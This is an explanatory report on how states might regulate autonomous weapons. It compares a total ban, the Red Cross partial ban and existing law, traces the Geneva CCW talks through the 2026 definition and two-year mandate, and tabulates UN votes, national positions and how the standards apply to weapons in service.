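States could ban all autonomous weapons, ban some and limit the rest, or rely on existing law. Two hypothetical swarms of 20 drones each illustrate the difference. One stays within five kilometres of a frigate in the open sea and destroys incoming missiles and drones. The other spends an hour searching 100 square kilometres of farmland for enemy vehicles. In both, software steers the drones and searches for, identifies, selects and engages targets, while a person watches and can abort. The frigate's crew has a short, fairly reliable radio link to its swarm, but jamming may cut the inland operator's link.

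| | Swarm defending the frigate | Swarm hunting vehicles inland |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Illegal, unless the treaty exempts defensive weapons | Illegal |
| Partial ban with limits | Legal if it is predictable, civilians are absent and the crew can stop it in time | Illegal if unpredictable; otherwise legal only against clearly military vehicles, in an area without civilians |
| Existing law | Probably legal | Depends on the place and the commander's checks; illegal if civilian vehicles are likely to trigger attacks |

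A total ban would be the simplest rule to state, and it would stop the inland swarm without any argument about farmland. But it would also remove a defence that threatens few civilians. If the ban used the Pentagon's broad definition of an autonomous weapon, it would also cover Phalanx, which navies would be very unlikely to agree to give up. Exempting defensive weapons would lead to another dispute, because the same drones could escort a ship into an enemy's harbour.

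The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a partial ban. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, only where civilians are absent, and with limits on time, area and the number of strikes. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Where that is impossible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

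This would barely affect the frigate's swarm as long as it attacked only missiles and drones. It would restrict a navy more if the swarm were meant to stop speedboats, since a speedboat isn't military by nature and has people aboard. The crew would have to select each boat themselves. Inland, the swarm could not attack ordinary trucks, and the condition about civilians would rule out attacks in most inhabited countryside. The commander could still use the drones as semi-autonomous weapons by selecting a particular column before launch.

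Governments that prefer existing law say it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The ICRC agrees that a strict legal review should already lead to many of the limits it wants, but objects that states disagree about what the law requires and that a treaty would settle this for everyone. DiNapoli notes that the United States is one of only a handful of countries that formally conduct such reviews, although his source dates from 2006. Under existing law, two careful commanders could look at the same farmland and reach opposite conclusions about the swarm, and outsiders might learn which one was wrong only after an attack.

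Landmines are the closest precedent, because a mine, like a fully automated weapon, attacks whatever sets it off. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC credits the ban with vastly reducing the number of victims. It also points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had fielded them and which still allows the use of lasers against equipment.

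The mine ban also supports the sceptics. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian attack. A partial ban on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if they came to believe that the banned weapons would save them in a war. That risk is smaller for a ban on weapons that target individual people than for a ban on weapons that stop tanks, because an army facing invasion needs anti-tank weapons more.

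## What have governments agreed on autonomous weapons?

Governments have agreed on a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons and on a general need for human control and judgment, but neither agreement is legally binding. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to draw up an international "instrument". They have not decided whether it will be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. For now, the binding rules are those in the law of war that apply to every weapon.

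### One objection is enough

Governments hold talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Most of its rules are in protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which protocols to join. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

Members have discussed these weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. Both the group and the convention's conferences work by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* explains that members often agree on some wording very late on the final night, but drop other much-discussed provisions because somebody still objects.

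Deciding by consensus helps keep the main military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. India and Japan both cited those powers' presence as a reason to keep the talks in Geneva. But progress is slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its most recent protocol, from 2003, is about clearing explosives left behind after a war.

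### The eleven principles of 2019

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They confirmed that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, since nobody can hold a machine to account. They also agreed that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful and consider the risk that terrorists might acquire it.

The principles are not binding and ban nothing. They allow people and machines to interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, but set no minimum for that interaction. A government could switch on the harbour patrol boat from the earlier examples, leave it to choose its own targets and still claim to follow the principles, because people had tested the boat, decided where to use it and would answer for the results.

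States found it difficult to agree on anything firmer. In 2021 their proposals ranged from a treaty to no further measures, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that they could not agree on conclusions. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its use. Those are the right limits for a drone that nobody can supervise, but each state decides when they are necessary.

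### The definition of September 2026

According to United Nations (2025), the group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the task left open what kind of instrument this would be, states that want a treaty and states that reject one could work on the same document, known as the "rolling text". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it for more than two years, and the group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026.

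The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. At the group's session that September, delegations had discussed new Red Cross wording on the weapons' critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The words "identify" and "lethal" can both narrow the definition. If software must identify targets as well as select and attack them, a weapon might fall outside the definition when a person labels the objects on its screen, even though the software then chooses which one to hit. "Lethal" might exclude a drone designed to destroy vehicles, although it could kill the people inside.

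On the last day, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the definition in paragraph 25 of the final text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group had rejected proposals to base it on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore counts as autonomous even if its crew always chooses them. That would settle the status of a drone like Altius, which the Pentagon's definitions leave unclear.

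The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", as in the Pentagon's directive, covers a particular formation that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, but not a whole category of targets from which the system chooses. As with the directive, it is unclear whether the phrase still covers a formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

### What the text requires of people

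A few days later, in den Bosch presented the result to diplomats preparing for the convention's review conference. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the text requires control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It also requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

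Indirect control could cover a great deal. Before the text was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the text did not require constant, direct human control, and that a weapon could perform functions by itself within mission parameters a person had already authorised. On this reading, an officer who approves a search area in the morning is still in control of an attack there in the afternoon, even if the radio link has failed.

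Some states had wanted more, and in March 2026 several pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). At an earlier meeting, one delegation proposed banning any system that does not allow for such control or for meaningful human control, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports. In September, the chair, the United States and Turkey described the agreed wording simply as "control" and "human judgment".

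The text contains prohibitions, which France's delegate called clear. But Turkey maintained that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. If Turkey is right, the text bans only what the law of war already forbids, such as a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target. In August, ICRC (2026) had recommended adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the targets of all others to objects that are military by nature, which suggests that the draft had neither.

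It is less clear what happened to the limits on target, duration and area. In den Bosch mentioned measures for exercising control but did not list them. France named several subjects that still needed work, including how far a system may change its own mission parameters. This question matters because a limit on area offers little protection if the software is allowed to change it. Legal reviews of modified weapons, for example after a software update, were also left for later.

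Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report, which is consistent with Austria's account of late changes. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. The United States was much more positive, and praised the definition and the paragraphs on control in particular.

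### Two more years

The review conference, held every five years, ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

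Russia had said in September that it would work constructively towards a new mandate, but that the group should remain a forum for discussion. At the conference, its objections to procedural rules led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus.

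The new mandate lasts two years. The expert group is to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

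Earlier mandates offer some support for both views. The December 2021 mandate, which United Nations (2022) reproduces, already required the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and no binding rule followed. The group's task has since changed from elaborating "possible measures" to elaborating "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now the instrument itself. This is progress in the wording, but any member can still block the result in 2028.

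The timetable is also closer to what the United States wanted than to what the seven countries proposed. In September the American delegate had said the work would almost certainly need several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups. The seven wanted to finish in one year, using the text the group had just agreed.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has taken up the subject every year since 2023. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they pass by majority vote, so they show how much support there is when nobody has a veto. Votes take place first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, and then in the full Assembly. The committee's votes were as follows:

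| | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | Not reported | Not reported | Negotiation of an instrument |

In 2023 states voted to collect opinions on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 almost as many voted for the more ambitious step of negotiating. This makes it harder to argue that the early resolutions won majorities only because they were so modest.

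The most important change was that the United States voted against the 2025 resolution after supporting those of 2023 and 2024. Russia voted against all three. India opposed the first and abstained on the second, while China abstained on the first. The ICRC's statement about the 2026 vote, quoted by A News, gives only the number in favour, so it does not show whether the United States voted no again.

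A vote for a resolution is also a weaker commitment than an offer to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states declared in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026 the number had risen to more than 70, including 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). This was rapid growth, but the total was still less than half the number of states that voted for the 2026 resolution.

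### A treaty without the main military powers

Some campaigners and states want to move the negotiations from Geneva to the UN General Assembly. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate on states "weaponizing" the consensus rule. In the Assembly, no single state could block a treaty, and countries outside the convention could take part. An Assembly treaty could also cover police use of autonomous weapons, while the convention's rules are for armed conflict.

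The UN General Assembly has adopted an arms treaty without consensus before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

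The main objection is that such a treaty would cover few of the weapons. In November, the United States (which makes the Switchblade), Russia (the V2U) and Israel (the Harpy) opposed the plan for binding rules. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. If all four stayed out, their armies could keep using these weapons. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the same weakness, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

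Even South Africa, which wants a clear mandate to negotiate, warned against moving the talks to another forum. South Korea and India warned that parallel talks might produce competing rules. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might still have some effect on countries that refuse to join, because its members could stop selling those countries parts or refuse to host their weapons.

A treaty made in Geneva would bind the main powers only if they joined it, and the objection also assumes that they would. Members of the convention can decline any protocol, and the United States did not join the 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons until 2009. Consensus produces a weaker text that the main powers can accept when states adopt it, but it does not ensure that they will ever ratify it.

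Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 members is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 as ready to negotiate. But those 66 might not all support this route, and Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so a single country might still block the protocol.

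### Where the main states stand

Nearly all states say that people should control these weapons, but they differ on whether new law is needed and on who decides how much control is enough. The statements below come mostly from the September meetings. Ukraine's position comes from the Guardian, as relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

| | New binding rules | Human control | Next step wanted in 2026 |
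|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Supports the September wording on control and human judgment | Several more years of expert talks, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | Opposed | Necessary, but each state should decide its form | More discussion in the same group |
| China | Has proposed a narrow ban | A total lack of it is one condition for that ban | A mandate that every member accepts |
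| India | Sceptical | Wants states to compare how they apply the agreed principles | More deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |
| United Kingdom | Took no position in September | Requires "context-appropriate human involvement" | A mandate with broad support |
| Ukraine | Supported or would accept a protocol | Not reported | Not reported |
| Austria and the other six sponsors | Want a treaty | People must always remain in control, in Austria's words | Negotiations lasting one year |

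Russia's position restricts its own forces the least. Russia sees no reason for extra limits on autonomous weapons because it considers existing law sufficient and argues that these weapons could reduce harm in war. If each state chooses its own form of control, other governments would have little basis for objecting to a drone like the V2U, whose operator may have no contact with it after launch.

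In a 2022 paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways people do not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a stop button. China could therefore support a treaty that restricted almost none of its own weapons.

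France has moved closer to the states that want a treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2021) listed it among the countries opposed to a pre-emptive ban. In September 2026, France's delegate said that the new mandate could be a mandate to negotiate, though France would accept a weaker one to reach consensus. France can oppose a pre-emptive ban and still be open to negotiations because it favours banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

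### British and NATO standards

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the attack or setting limits beforehand. A commander could therefore meet the standard with a drone that has no radio link, provided that the limits on its area, time and targets suit the situation. The policy does not define which limits would be suitable for a village, for example.

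NATO's principles for military AI, adopted in 2021, put more emphasis on stopping a system that goes wrong. They call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This second condition would be hard to meet for a drone flying without a communications link, unless the drone could detect its own error and shut down. The principles are a political commitment among allies, not a treaty, and they apply only to AI, so they may not cover an older automatic gun.

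### Which weapons would these texts restrict?

The UN definition determines only which weapons a future instrument would cover, so meeting it does not make a weapon illegal. The table applies it and three other standards to weapons already in service, whatever country owns them.

| | UN definition, September 2026 | China's five features | Red Cross proposal | British standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
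| Phalanx, automatic mode | Covered | Not banned; the crew can stop it | Allowed against missiles, under supervision | Met; the crew supervises |
| Molniya, signal lost after lock-on | Not covered; the operator chose the target | Not banned | Not covered | Operator selects the target |
| Brimstone, indirect mode | Covered, unless the crew chose a particular formation | Not banned; no sign that it learns | Allowed only against clearly military targets, away from civilians and with a way to disable itself | Met, if the crew's limits suit the place |
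| V2U without a link, as reported | Covered | Probably not banned; no sign that it learns in flight | Banned if unpredictable or aimed at people; otherwise tightly limited | Depends on limits set before launch |

Only the Red Cross proposal would clearly change how armies use these weapons. It would hardly affect Phalanx, but it would keep the V2U away from markets and ordinary traffic. Russia launches the Molniya in far larger numbers, but none of the four would do much about it because a person selects its targets.

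The same is probably true of many long-range attack drones. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) illustrates the dangers of autonomous weapons with LUCAS, a cheap American drone that the United States used against Iran in February 2026. LUCAS steers itself to a target and explodes on impact. The article does not say who searches for, identifies or selects that target, or whether anyone can abort the attack. If an officer enters the target before launch, LUCAS is a semi-autonomous weapon, and a treaty based on the September definition would not cover it.
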